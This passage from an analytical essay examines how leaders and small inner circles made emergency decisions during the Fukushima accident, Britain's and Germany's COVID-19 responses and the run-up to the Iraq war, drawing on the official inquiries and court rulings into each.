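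Officials in the basement passed news from the plant up to the ministers, but the ministers did not pass down the reasoning behind their decisions. The committee had already found, in the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, that these officials did not fully know what the ministers were discussing. Kan had cut himself off from the people whose job was to coordinate the ministries.

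The small group was badly informed too. When the building around the Unit 1 reactor exploded at 3.36 p.m. on 12 March, its members found out from television. Takekuro had expected to give a short briefing and go home, but he became the main link to TEPCO, with only a mobile phone, until the company sent three more people with fax machines and computers on 13 March. TEPCO's head office had a video link to the plant throughout, but almost no one in NISA's emergency centre realised this, and nobody thought to ask for a terminal.

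### A regulator without answers

At about 5 p.m. on 11 March Kan asked the head of NISA, Nobuaki Terasaka, where the plant's emergency generators were. Terasaka could not tell him. Forty minutes later Kaieda brought NISA officials to ask Kan to declare a nuclear emergency. Kan asked whether the reactors might melt or explode and what the law said. The officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the legislation. Kan left briefly for a meeting with other party leaders, then approved the declaration by 6.30. The government issued it at 7.03, more than two hours after TEPCO had reported that the plant met the legal conditions for one.

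The government probably could not have saved Unit 1 even without the delay. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from the parliamentary inquiry, includes a later TEPCO analysis suggesting that the unit's fuel began to be damaged at about 6.50 p.m. TEPCO's executives had told Kan that the batteries for the cooling systems would last about eight hours, which would have given him until nearly midnight. But Unit 1's system had already stopped working. Staff at the plant believed it was running, and none of them had years of experience operating it. The mistake about how much time was left therefore began at the plant, and no one in Tokyo was able to detect it.

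Kan soon lost confidence in the regulator. On 13 March an official hurriedly transferred from the ministry's energy conservation department replaced NISA's senior staff in the fifth-floor meetings. 't Hart argues that Kan made the problem worse by being opinionated and loud, which made it hard to tell him things he did not want to hear, and cites his harsh treatment of the head of the regulator. 't Hart contributed to the independent inquiry, so his view and its findings are not separate evidence. The two explanations are compatible, because a prime minister who shouts makes an adviser even less likely to admit not knowing the answer.

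### The forecasts that did not arrive

The plan gave most decisions about the surrounding area to a local headquarters about five kilometres from the plant. Many of its staff could not get there, and the earthquake had cut its power and communications. The headquarters also had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, although another ministry had called for such measures in 2009. The staff left for Fukushima, the prefectural capital, on 15 March. Some had been looking after patients in a hospital inside the evacuation zone, and left before soldiers had finished moving the patients out.

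The local headquarters also lacked legal authority. Kan could have delegated his powers to it, and NISA drafted the notice, but NISA officials never asked him to approve it. Local officials asked several times whether he had delegated them. When no one gave them a clear answer, they assumed that he had and went on making decisions about evacuation. They had little choice, but they were acting without legal authority, like the Dutch police commanders who called in reinforcements on their own.

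Japan had spent three decades and 12 billion yen on SPEEDI, a computer system for forecasting where radioactive material would spread. It was designed to use figures on how much was escaping from the reactors, but these were missing. The system could still run on wind and weather data, but the Nuclear Safety Commission did not start publishing forecasts until about ten days after the accident. By then some residents had fled to places where radiation was comparatively high.

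Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compare the inquiries' views on this. The parliamentary commission thought the forecasts would have been too inaccurate to use. The government committee and the independent inquiry thought they could have helped officials choose evacuation zones. The independent inquiry also found that the forecasts did not reach the prime minister's office because the agencies had so little confidence in the system. The view that the forecasts could have helped is more convincing. Without release figures, a forecast cannot show how much radiation people will receive, but it can show which way the wind is likely to carry the material. A minister who saw one could at least have asked whether people were heading in that direction.

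Japan's government enlarged the evacuation zone several times within 24 hours. The independent inquiry criticised this but accepted that it might have protected most residents from exposure.

The government also explained itself poorly. Kan was reluctant to face the press, so Edano spoke for the government. 't Hart thinks Edano did the job admirably but could not make up for delays and contradictions in what the government told people. The parliamentary commission found that officials had put accuracy ahead of speed. That is usually sensible, but people deciding whether to leave home could not wait for certainty. Edano could have told them early what the government did not know.

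### The flight to the plant

At about 2 a.m. on 12 March Kan decided he needed to talk to the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, in person. The local headquarters was not working, and his office was making decisions without knowing the state of the reactors. Edano warned him that the trip would bring him political criticism. Kan did not consider sending anyone else, because he believed he knew more about nuclear technology than his ministers did. He left by 6.15 a.m. with Madarame, his main nuclear adviser, and met Yoshida about an hour later.

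Critics accused Kan of delaying the work by visiting the plant, above all the release of pressure from Unit 1. None of the three inquiries found that he had. TEPCO began preparing for the release at around midnight and managed it only at about 2 p.m., long after Kan had left. The government committee still thought it unwise for the person leading the whole response to go to the accident site, and the parliamentary commission found that the visit had done no good. It also took both Kan and Madarame away from Tokyo for those hours, while Kan was also dealing with a tsunami that had devastated the coast.

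### Who ordered a halt to the seawater?

At 7.04 that evening, workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1 to cool it. Seawater can ruin a reactor, and some critics suspected that TEPCO had delayed for that reason. TEPCO denied this in *The Decision to Inject Seawater*.

In Tokyo, Kan was asking whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. Neither Madarame nor NISA's deputy head gave him a proper answer. Kan did not know that Kaieda had already ordered the injection or that workers were preparing it, and someone had told him the decision was not urgent. Because Kan had not approved the injection, TEPCO told the plant to stop, but Yoshida kept pumping anyway.

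Kan therefore did not order a halt, but the pumping continued only because Yoshida disobeyed his own company. This is a case of the situational dominance that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin described. The independent inquiry praised Yoshida's courage but found it worrying that the response had depended on it.

In May 2011 Shinzo Abe, then an opposition politician, wrote that Kan was responsible for stopping the seawater, and Kan sued him for libel. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case in December 2015, finding that Kan had behaved in a way that could have led to an interruption. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2017. The District Court's finding is narrower than Abe's accusation and fits what the inquiries found. People who hear about a prime minister's question can treat it as an order if they are afraid to act without his approval.

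### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

By the night of 14 March, Unit 2 was so dangerous that Yoshida considered evacuating everyone except the people needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned Terasaka, Kaieda and Edano to ask for their approval, but did not say clearly that anyone would stay. Kaieda and Edano thought he meant everyone would leave, while Terasaka thought he meant only some of the workers.

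The ministers debated until about 3 a.m. without clearly understanding what was happening at Unit 2, where the pressure had fallen far enough for workers to inject water. Edano then told Kan, who immediately said that a full withdrawal was unacceptable. Kan feared that TEPCO would lose control of the plant's reactors and those at a second plant nearby. At about 4 a.m. he asked Shimizu whether TEPCO meant to withdraw, and Shimizu said no.

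The recordings contain evidence for both readings. At 7.55 p.m. on 14 March a TEPCO executive asked when "all the people" would leave the site, and 25 minutes later Shimizu said the company had not yet decided on a "final evacuation". But TEPCO staff spent that night asking for fire engines and electrical specialists, and planning to reconnect the power on 16 March. They would hardly have done this if they were about to abandon the plant.

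The government committee could not confirm that TEPCO had considered a full withdrawal, but did not rule it out. The parliamentary commission called the affair a misunderstanding and held Shimizu mainly responsible. The independent inquiry remained suspicious because it found it odd that a company president would phone ministers in the middle of the night about moving some of his staff. The government committee pointed out that Kan and Edano had already reprimanded Shimizu for keeping them uninformed, so he had reason to report even a partial withdrawal himself. A misunderstanding is the most likely explanation, although Kaieda and Edano had good grounds for what they believed.

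### A headquarters inside TEPCO

The scare led Kan to his most useful decision, which was to put a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices. He proposed it while he waited for Shimizu, and the group concluded that the law allowed him to order it. Shimizu agreed without an order. At about 5.30 a.m. on 15 March Kan went to TEPCO and announced that he would lead the new headquarters, with Kaieda and Shimizu as his deputies. He told the staff that evacuation was not an option "when the very survival of Japan is at stake".

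About half an hour later an explosion damaged the Unit 4 building, and Unit 2 began to release large amounts of radioactive material. The headquarters was set up too late to prevent that. But officials could now see and hear what TEPCO knew, and the government committee found that this closed the information gap. A video terminal in NISA's emergency centre might have closed much of it on the first day.

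### Harmful meddling or needed correction?

| Inquiry | Evidence it gathered | Kan's intervention at the plant | The joint headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government committee | Nearly 800 interviews, in private, with no power to compel witnesses | Inappropriate from the outset, though the government should step in if the operator's response is inadequate | A practical fix, but not a model for the future |
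| Parliamentary commission | Interviews with 1,167 people, many in public, and access to parliament's investigative powers | Disrupted the chain of command and made the accident worse | Made TEPCO more inclined to wait for orders |
| Independent inquiry | More than 300 interviews, but TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | Usually had no effect or caused confusion and stress | Helped to some extent, as did Kan's refusal of a withdrawal |

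The parliamentary commission's verdict is the harshest, and it is harsher than the commission's own findings on the separate episodes. The commission concluded that Kan's visit did not hinder the work and that the confusion over seawater did not affect the pumping. It had stronger evidence about the chain of command. Kan's office demanded information directly from TEPCO, which added to the confusion at the plant, and the company's managers began to defer to politicians on matters that were their own responsibility.

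The government committee provides the best evidence on how much the advice from the prime minister's office mattered. Yoshida had usually done what it advised, or was about to, when the advice arrived. But on several occasions he and TEPCO disagreed with the advice and gave it priority anyway, in decisions about seawater for Unit 1, the release of pressure at Unit 2 and fresh water for Unit 3. These cases show that politicians influenced engineering decisions they were not qualified to make, but they don't show how much damage resulted.

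The independent inquiry explained more fully why Kan intervened. The emergency manuals did not allow for several disasters at once, and before 15 March no one had explained to him in practical terms how to use them. He and his colleagues were frightened, and they distrusted TEPCO and NISA, with reason. All three inquiries agreed that the planned system had failed.

Kan was right to force TEPCO to share information, because ministers could not protect the public without it and the normal channels had broken down. He had much less reason to involve himself in how to cool a reactor. Boin and his co-authors advise central officials to hold back while people on the spot can cope, and to take charge when agencies clash or the crisis overwhelms local capacity. The local headquarters was overwhelmed, so Kan had to take over its work on evacuation. But Yoshida was still making sound decisions about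 the reactors, and needed equipment and specialists more than advice.

### Blame and lessons

The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the nuclear industry's history, feared that Kan's committee would blame its past governments. So it pushed for the parliamentary commission, the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. But Lukner and Sakaki find that Kan's committee said little about the close ties between past governments and the power companies, which the parliamentary commission condemned as collusion. The rivalry therefore produced a fuller account than a single inquiry would have.

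TEPCO is a clearer example of blame hindering learning. In June 2012 its own investigation maintained that no one could have anticipated such a large tsunami. That October, under pressure from critics and outside experts, the company admitted that it could have prevented the disaster. It had known that safety improvements were needed but had feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. Fear of blame had discouraged it from acting before the accident and from being candid afterwards.

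Criminal courts did not convict anyone in TEPCO's leadership. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and a former vice-president, Sakae Muto, on charges of professional negligence. Lower courts had found that the two men could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size with enough certainty to require them to shut the plant. The acquittals do not contradict the inquiries, which judged whether institutions had prepared properly, not whether individuals had committed a crime.

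Japan quickly changed its regulator, replacing NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Japan seems to have learned less about how to run a crisis from the prime minister's office. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up to the independent inquiry, says that the office again lacked an effective command structure during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the bureaucracy again could not switch quickly to emergency work.

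## Who decided on COVID-19 restrictions in Britain and Germany?

The COVID-19 pandemic kept governments making emergency decisions for about two years, whereas the most dangerous phase of the Fukushima accident lasted a few days. The longer timescale weakens the usual case for leaving decisions to a very small group. A few people may have to order a first lockdown before anyone else can study it, but they have more time to consult before a second. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson and a handful of ministers and advisers still made most of the important decisions for England. In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel negotiated restrictions with the leaders of the sixteen states, in a conference that had no legal power to impose them.

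### From the emergency committee to the "Quad"

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, explains how the British group formed. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published it on 20 November 2025.

The government began with COBR, the emergency committee it uses for terrorist attacks and floods. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the first meetings because existing plans made his department responsible for pandemics. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, noted at the time that Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response. Hallett concludes that no single department could have led in an emergency that affected all of them, and that Johnson, who took the chair in early March, should have done so by 18 February.

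Downing Street also had a poor idea of how well the health department was coping. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that Hancock gave Downing Street unjustified assurances and that Chris Wormald, the department's top official, did not correct them. By the time the inquiry criticised him for this, Wormald had become head of the civil service.

| Period in 2020 | Main forum | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
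| January to mid-March | COBR | Ministers and officials from across government, with Hancock and then Johnson in the chair |
| Mid-March to mid-May | A daily meeting at 9.15 a.m., with four groups of ministers reporting to it | Johnson and the groups' chairs: Hancock (health), Michael Gove (public services), Rishi Sunak (the economy) and Dominic Raab (international issues) |
| From April | The "Quad" | Raab, Gove, Hancock and Sunak, joined by Johnson after he recovered from COVID-19 |
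| From late May | Two cabinet committees, Covid-S for strategy and Covid-O for operations | Johnson chaired the first, with six other ministers; Gove usually chaired the second, with Sunak, Hancock and others as needed |

The four groups of ministers worked badly. Their subjects overlapped, and each chair was supposed to scrutinise his own department. Gove later told the inquiry that there was "a danger in having a department mark its own homework". Because Hancock chaired the health group, other ministers had little chance to question his department about ventilators and protective equipment.

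In May, Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed these arrangements. Their review led to the two cabinet committees and the Covid-19 Taskforce, a team of officials who brought together evidence on health, the economy and society. Until then, Hancock's department had often argued to Johnson for protecting health and Sunak's Treasury for protecting the economy, as if he had to choose between them. A short, early lockdown might have protected both if it had reduced infections enough to avoid a longer one, but no team was responsible for assessing this.

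The taskforce also had a drawback. MacNamara said that because the government relied on one small team for advice on almost every part of people's lives, it missed some of the arguments that other departments would have made.

The committees changed more than the people. In March the inner circle was Johnson, the four ministers who became the Quad, the scientific advisers Vallance and Chris Whitty, the cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill, and Johnson's political advisers, above all Dominic Cummings. In the autumn the taskforce arranged for Johnson to discuss decisions with Sunak, Hancock, Gove, Whitty and Vallance before a formal committee met. Simon Case had replaced Sedwill in September, and Cummings stayed until November.

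### What was left for the Cabinet

The Cabinet is formally the British government's highest decision-making body, but it usually heard about restrictions too late to change them. COBR decided on the first lockdown, and the Cabinet did not discuss it until after Johnson had announced it on television on 23 March. The Quad decided how to ease that lockdown, and the Cabinet saw the plan the day before publication. In October, Covid-O chose a second lockdown for England. Newspapers were already reporting the decision when the Cabinet met, a few hours before the announcement.

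Johnson and Sunak both told the inquiry that the Cabinet had taken the key decisions. The Cabinet did meet and discuss the virus throughout, as a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) states, but that doesn't answer the criticism. Sedwill said he had to remind Johnson to involve the Cabinet in forming decisions as well as approving them, and Gove accepted that it should sometimes have been involved earlier.

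With fewer ministers checking proposals, advisers who knew little about government could turn an idea into policy very quickly. MacNamara described having to stop a plan to reopen schools under different conditions in different places, as an experiment, without telling families why. She objected to hiding the experiment from families but not to testing what worked.

Parliament's role was limited as well. Ministers made the lockdown rules under public health law, which let them act first and seek approval later. The House of Commons approved the first lockdown regulations on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. It approved the second lockdown by 516 votes to 38 the day before that lockdown began, which shows that Parliament could vote in advance when the government allowed time.

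### Whose voices were missing?

Most of the people managing the response were white, middle-aged men. MacNamara told the inquiry that from about April 2020 there were hardly any women in the important meetings, and that those who attended sat at the back or joined by video with their cameras off. Her review found that colleagues talked over junior women or ignored them. Lee Cain, Johnson's communications director, said the lack of diversity meant that problems were missed.

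Hallett links this to particular omissions. The group gave little thought to how lockdown would affect victims of domestic abuse, and at first it made no provision for abortions when clinics were closed. From 30 March the government let women take both abortion pills at home, a week after it had published and then withdrawn the same permission. Johnson conceded that "too many meetings were too male dominated" but denied that he had ignored the effects on women. We can't know whether a more balanced group would have noticed these problems sooner, but the wider Cabinet was more diverse, and Johnson could have consulted it in the slower months without losing anything.

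The inquiry also found a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government. It blamed much of this on Cummings, who sent offensive and misogynistic messages, and criticised Johnson for letting him continue. Cummings made decisions that belonged to the prime minister and helped to push Sedwill out. Afterwards, some officials were less willing to challenge others.

Johnson replied that a "disputatious culture" was better than one that quietly accepted whatever he or the scientists said, and that the bad behaviour did not affect decisions. His first point is a reasonable defence of open argument, but if the loudest people win, not every side gets a fair hearing.

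Cummings did much harm to the group, but he also made one of its most useful interventions. The inquiry commends him for recognising in mid-March that the policy of slowing the virus would leave hospitals overwhelmed, and for pressing for a change of strategy. Officials had been slow to press that conclusion on Johnson.

### Better committees, the same delay

The new committees did not prevent a second failure in the autumn, when the government had far better data and ample warning. On the morning of 18 September Case told Hancock that Johnson was warming to a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to reduce infections. By the evening Johnson preferred tougher local rules. He announced a national lockdown on 31 October, six weeks after scientists first advised new restrictions.

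Officials found these reversals exhausting. Case complained in August that Johnson "changes strategic direction every day". On 25 October, less than a week before the lockdown announcement, Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson was arguing for letting the virus spread. Johnson told the inquiry that he did not recognise the words in the notes and had sometimes spoken bluntly so that others would feel free to do the same.

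Hallett suggests Johnson might have decided sooner if he had used the Cabinet properly. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own health restrictions, and their experience gives only limited support to her suggestion.

The Welsh Cabinet took a full part in decisions and usually reached them by consensus. Yet its two-week lockdown did not start until 23 October, although ministers had received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions. According to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. In Scotland, First Minister Nicola Sturgeon took decisions with a small group and often left other ministers out. Her government nevertheless imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

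Four governments are too few to show whether consultation helps or harms, and the virus did not spread equally in the places they governed. But the comparison suggests that a leader's willingness to act early mattered more for infections than the number of ministers involved. The stronger argument for involving the Cabinet is that its members shared responsibility for rules that closed schools and kept people from visiting dying relatives.

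### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry summarised the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". It called February 2020 a lost month and found that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent.

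The number comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. In a 2021 paper, the team fitted a model of the virus's spread to data on cases, hospital patients and deaths in each English region, then ran it again with lockdown starting a week earlier. First-wave deaths in the model fell from about 48,600 to 25,600. If infections roughly doubled in the last week before lockdown, starting a week sooner would have roughly halved the wave that followed.

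Even if the model is right, an earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives, because the model's range for deaths ran from 15,900 to 38,400. The estimate also assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown as well on 16 March as they did on 23 March, and that the lockdown caused the fall in infections. Many people had already begun to stay at home in the week before the 23 March lockdown, after the government advised them to avoid social contact. If their caution was already slowing the virus, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates.

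In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson made the best-known criticism of the inquiry, accusing it of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News). Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Heneghan had advised Johnson against a second lockdown in September 2020, and Ferguson's modelling had helped persuade the government to order the first. But the criticism of the wording is fair, because the report says an earlier lockdown "would have resulted" in fewer deaths, which gives the figure more certainty than a model can provide.

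The figure also does not show that the UK's total of 227,000 deaths in the pandemic would have been lower, and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the report does not claim this. People who escaped infection in the spring could still have caught the virus in the autumn. Whether they did would have depended on later decisions, several of which the government also made late.

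The inquiry found that ministers had no acceptable alternative to a lockdown by 23 March, but that they had put themselves in that position. Milder restrictions in early March, when there were fewer cases, might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

### Replies and reforms

In a written statement, Keir Starmer (2025), who was prime minister when the report appeared, acknowledged its findings and repeated its conclusion that the government had failed to learn and had made the same mistakes again. Senior Conservatives were less receptive. The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* records that Gove warned against "oversimplifying" the conclusions, while the former health minister Nadine Dorries called the report sensationalist. Bereaved families criticised Johnson's silence, but he soon called the report incoherent in his Daily Mail column.

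The 19 recommendations cover scientific advice, protection for vulnerable people, decision-making, public communication, emergency law and cooperation between the four governments. The inquiry recommends that COBR handle only the first phase of a pandemic. After that, one group of ministers should handle strategy and another operations, with a taskforce to support them and a guaranteed role for the Cabinet. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the inquiry does not detail how these structures should work.

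The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026, broadly agreeing with the recommendations, some of which it had already adopted. Its crisis manual, the Amber Book, now recommends two cabinet committees and a taskforce for long emergencies, and officials tested parts of the taskforce in a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The government also promised formal arrangements for replacing a prime minister who falls ill, as Johnson did.

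The government was less willing to limit ministers. The inquiry had asked that Parliament normally approve major restrictions in advance. Where ministers had to act first, it wanted the regulations to expire, typically within two months, and ministers to report to Parliament every two months. The government agreed that such safeguards can be useful but said the procedure should depend on the emergency. It refused to require assessments of the effect on children's rights, because officials might treat them as a formality.

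Its answer on decision-making also leaves the choice of committees to the prime minister of the day and contains no specific promise to involve the full Cabinet. A future prime minister could therefore follow the new manual and still present the Cabinet with decisions that had already been made.

### Germany's seventeen leaders

Merkel could not impose a lockdown on Germany as Johnson could on England. Germany's Infection Protection Act is a federal law, but it gave state governments the power to order most restrictions. To get similar rules everywhere, Merkel had to persuade all sixteen premiers.

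Germany's conference of minister-presidents with the chancellor met mostly by video. The constitution gives it no power to make law. Its agreements were political promises, and each went through several further steps before anyone had to obey it.

A state government turned the agreement into an ordinance, a set of legal rules that ministers can issue when a statute authorises them. The government could add exceptions or leave parts out. The ordinance applied only in that state, and a resident could challenge it in the administrative courts. In October 2020, for example, courts in Baden-Württemberg and Lower Saxony suspended bans on hotels taking guests from areas with many infections.

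Premiers often used their freedom to differ. Bavaria announced its own strict limits on leaving home on 20 March 2020, two days before the leaders agreed nationwide rules on social contact. Other premiers attached notes of dissent to agreements they otherwise accepted. This freedom let states respond to local conditions, but it also let a premier support a compromise and then weaken it at home the next day.

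German parliaments had more legal power than they used at first. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, could change the Infection Protection Act or end the national epidemic emergency it had declared in March 2020. State parliaments could pass a law in place of an ordinance, and some gave themselves the right to be consulted on ordinances or to approve them. But Merkel and the state premiers usually agreed on restrictions before members of parliament debated them.

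In October 2020 the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, urged its members to take a larger role. The next month they amended the Infection Protection Act to list the restrictions that states could order, such as closing restaurants and limiting private meetings. State governments had to publish their reasons for the restrictions, and ordinances would normally expire after four weeks unless the state extended them. These rules came eight months into the pandemic, but they gave the public some of the safeguards that the British inquiry called for five years later.

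### The Easter rest

The conference's weaknesses were most obvious on the night of 22 to 23 March 2021. A more infectious variant was spreading, few Germans had received a vaccine, and Easter was less than two weeks away. Several premiers, mainly from the north, wanted to let people take holidays within their own state, but Merkel thought this too dangerous.

The leaders began in the afternoon and soon reached a deadlock. They broke off for about six hours while Merkel conferred with a smaller group. That group proposed closing almost everything for five days, from Thursday 1 April to Easter Monday, an idea that was not in the papers prepared for the meeting. The Friday, Sunday and Monday were already public holidays. Thursday and Saturday would become "rest days", although food shops could open on the Saturday. The premiers agreed, and Merkel announced the plan at about 2:30 a.m.

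Nobody had worked out what a rest day meant legally. Employers asked whether they had to pay staff who stayed at home and whether factories that run continuously had to stop. Supermarkets feared crowds on the days before and after the closure. Governments had nine days to write rules covering all of this.

On 24 March Merkel called the premiers together again and withdrew the plan. She said the idea had been well meant but officials could not implement it properly in time. She called the mistake hers alone and asked the public to forgive her. Several premiers replied that they shared the responsibility, and they did, since any of them could have refused.

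Irish ministers had also agreed their bank guarantee overnight, but it committed the state by morning. The German plan still needed new rules before it could take effect, which gave companies and officials a day to point out the problems. The mistake was easy to reverse because the conference had no legal power, which is usually considered its main defect.

### The emergency brake

Three weeks before the Easter meeting, the leaders had agreed on an "emergency brake". Restrictions would return in any district where weekly new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. Some states did not apply it consistently. Brandenburg first set its threshold at 200, and Saarland announced that it would reopen more businesses after Easter. At the end of March, Merkel criticised the premiers on television for failing to do what they had promised.

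She then cancelled the next conference and asked the Bundestag to write the brake into federal law. In districts above the threshold, a household could meet only one other person, and most people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Schools had to stop teaching in person where there were more than 165 infections per 100,000 people.

The federal cabinet approved the bill on 13 April, the Bundestag passed it on 21 April by 342 votes to 250, and it came into force two days later. Members of parliament had time to amend it, and they moved the start of the curfew from 9 p.m. to 10 p.m. and lowered the threshold for closing schools from 200. The process took ten days, which would be too slow in the first hours of a crisis but was quick enough for a problem the conference had been discussing for weeks.

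The premiers lost much of their control, and Reiner Haseloff of Saxony-Anhalt called the law a low point for German federalism. The law was also harder to challenge, because its rules applied directly, without state ordinances that administrative courts could strike down. Opponents had to go to the Federal Constitutional Court instead. Infections peaked within days of the law taking effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the later fall it caused. The law expired at the end of June.

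Germany's Constitutional Court declined to suspend the curfew in May 2021 and gave its main rulings that November. It found that the curfew and the limits on contact were severe but justified in an extremely dangerous phase of the pandemic. It also found that parliament had enough evidence for its judgement, even though scientists disagreed, and had limited the rules by time and district. In a second ruling, the court recognised for the first time that children have a constitutional right to schooling. It accepted the school closures but said they became harder to justify the longer they lasted.

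In these rulings, the court decided whether the law was constitutional, which is a lower standard than whether it was wise, and it did so five months after the law had expired. One complainant had asked the court to exclude its president and another judge because they had attended a dinner at the chancellery that June, where the discussion included decision-making under uncertainty, but the court refused. The dinner does not show bias, but it was an avoidable risk to public confidence while the case was pending.

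In November 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Bavaria's early ban on leaving home without a good reason had been disproportionate, because the state could have limited contact between people instead. In the same month it upheld Saxony's contact restrictions.

Germany's political review started much later. In July 2025, the Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry with 14 members of parliament and 14 experts. It began work that September and is due to report by the end of June 2027. The far-right AfD had wanted an investigative committee, which could have compelled witnesses to testify. The commission lacks that power, so it is better suited to collecting lessons than to establishing who said what on the night leaders agreed to the Easter rest.

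### An inner circle and a bargaining table

| | Johnson's inner circle | Germany's leaders' conference |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Its ministers could make binding rules for England | None of its own; state governments had to issue ordinances |
| Representation | Senior ministers from one party | The federal government and all sixteen states, with premiers from five parties |
| Chance to object | The Cabinet and Parliament often learned of a decision too late to change it | States could depart from an agreement, and courts could suspend their ordinances |
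| Later accountability | A public inquiry that could compel evidence | Court rulings and a parliamentary commission with weaker powers |

The German group represented far more people, but only through their governments. Opposition parties in the Bundestag had a say only if they led a state, as the Greens and the Left each did. The Free Democrats and the AfD led none. The group was also no more balanced between men and women. On the night of the Easter rest, Merkel and two premiers were the only women among the seventeen leaders.

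Bargaining did not guarantee careful decisions either. Johnson's circle often failed to hear objections, whereas the German leaders heard many and then, to end the argument, accepted a plan that no one had examined. Each premier could claim to have been consulted, but none had been given time to ask how the plan would work.

Northern Ireland shows what can happen when such a body also holds legal power. Its Executive shares government between unionist and nationalist parties, and in November 2020 ministers spent four days arguing over whether to extend restrictions. Unionist ministers blocked the health minister's proposals with a voting rule meant to protect each community. The restrictions continued for one week, lapsed for a week and then returned for two. Hallett reports that the gap coincided with a 25 per cent rise in cases. A German premier who disagreed could set different rules in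 one state, but could not stop the other fifteen from acting.

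## What is lost when decisions are informal and unrecorded?

From August 2020 to early 2022, Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, discussed the pandemic with senior colleagues and advisers in meetings called Gold Command, usually the day before her Cabinet met. Nobody kept formal minutes. Sturgeon said this was because the group did not make decisions in the way the Cabinet did. But in June 2021 the Cabinet gave her its decision-making powers for the summer, with this group to support her. Hallett later found it difficult to establish what the group had discussed, who had attended and why.

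### What papers and minutes do

If ministers receive papers before a meeting, even those outside the inner circle can ask their own officials for advice and object while the decision is still open. The Iraq Inquiry quotes British civil service guidance from 2001, under which the minutes of a meeting should set out the conclusions, so that people know exactly what they have to do, and then the reasons. Later investigators most need the reasons, because they cannot judge how well a group weighed its evidence without knowing what the evidence was.

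Writing down what a group has agreed is especially useful in an emergency, when tired people understand the same words differently. If TEPCO had written even one sentence saying who would stay at Fukushima, Japan's ministers might have avoided hours of debate over whether the company meant to abandon the plant.

### Blair's inner circle and the Iraq war

Critics accused Tony Blair of "sofa government", meaning that he made decisions in informal talks with a few confidants, with few papers or written minutes. Two inquiries examined how this affected the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003.

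Robin Butler, a former cabinet secretary, led a review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which reported in July 2004. His committee found that officials had written good papers on Iraq but the Cabinet had not discussed them. Ministers outside the inner circle relied on what Blair and two or three colleagues told them. The committee warned that such informality "risks reducing the scope for informed collective political judgement". Gresham College's *Book launch* quotes the review's final paragraph in full, showing that the committee did not claim that an ideal system existed or that procedures as a whole had become less effective. Blair agreed that any small group planning a military operation would in future work formally as a cabinet committee.

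The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 that Blair had taken most decisions before the invasion with one minister at a time, or with Foreign Secretary Jack Straw, Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon and a few officials. Only some of these meetings had minutes. The cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy had last met about Iraq in March 1999.

The Chilcot inquiry listed eleven decisions that a group of ministers should have discussed, with advice agreed by senior officials from the departments. The Institute for Government's *Chilcot report system under strain* points out that this would have let departments advise their own ministers and let ministers challenge Blair.

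| Decision | What happened instead |
|---|---|
| What Blair should tell President Bush in April 2002 | A meeting beforehand looked at military options but not at the legal and political implications, and no one from the Foreign Office attended |
| What Blair should tell Bush in September 2002 | Blair had already written to Bush in July, "I will be with you, whatever"; Straw received a copy afterwards and Hoon did not |
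| Whether to send a large ground force, in January 2003 | The Cabinet had no substantive discussion of military options until 17 March, three days before the invasion |
| Whether Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations, in March 2003 | Blair decided this himself, and no one formally recorded his reasons |

The last of these is the most serious, because the legal case for war depended on it. On 14 March the office of the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". The inquiry called the reply perfunctory and could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on, so nobody can now check whether he had good reasons.

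On 17 March the Cabinet received a short statement that the war would be lawful, but not the advice of 7 March, in which Goldsmith had set out arguments on both sides and called a second UN resolution the safest course. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, had not seen that advice. But the ministers who had read it did not ask Goldsmith why his view had become firmer, so circulating a paper does not guarantee that anyone will question it.

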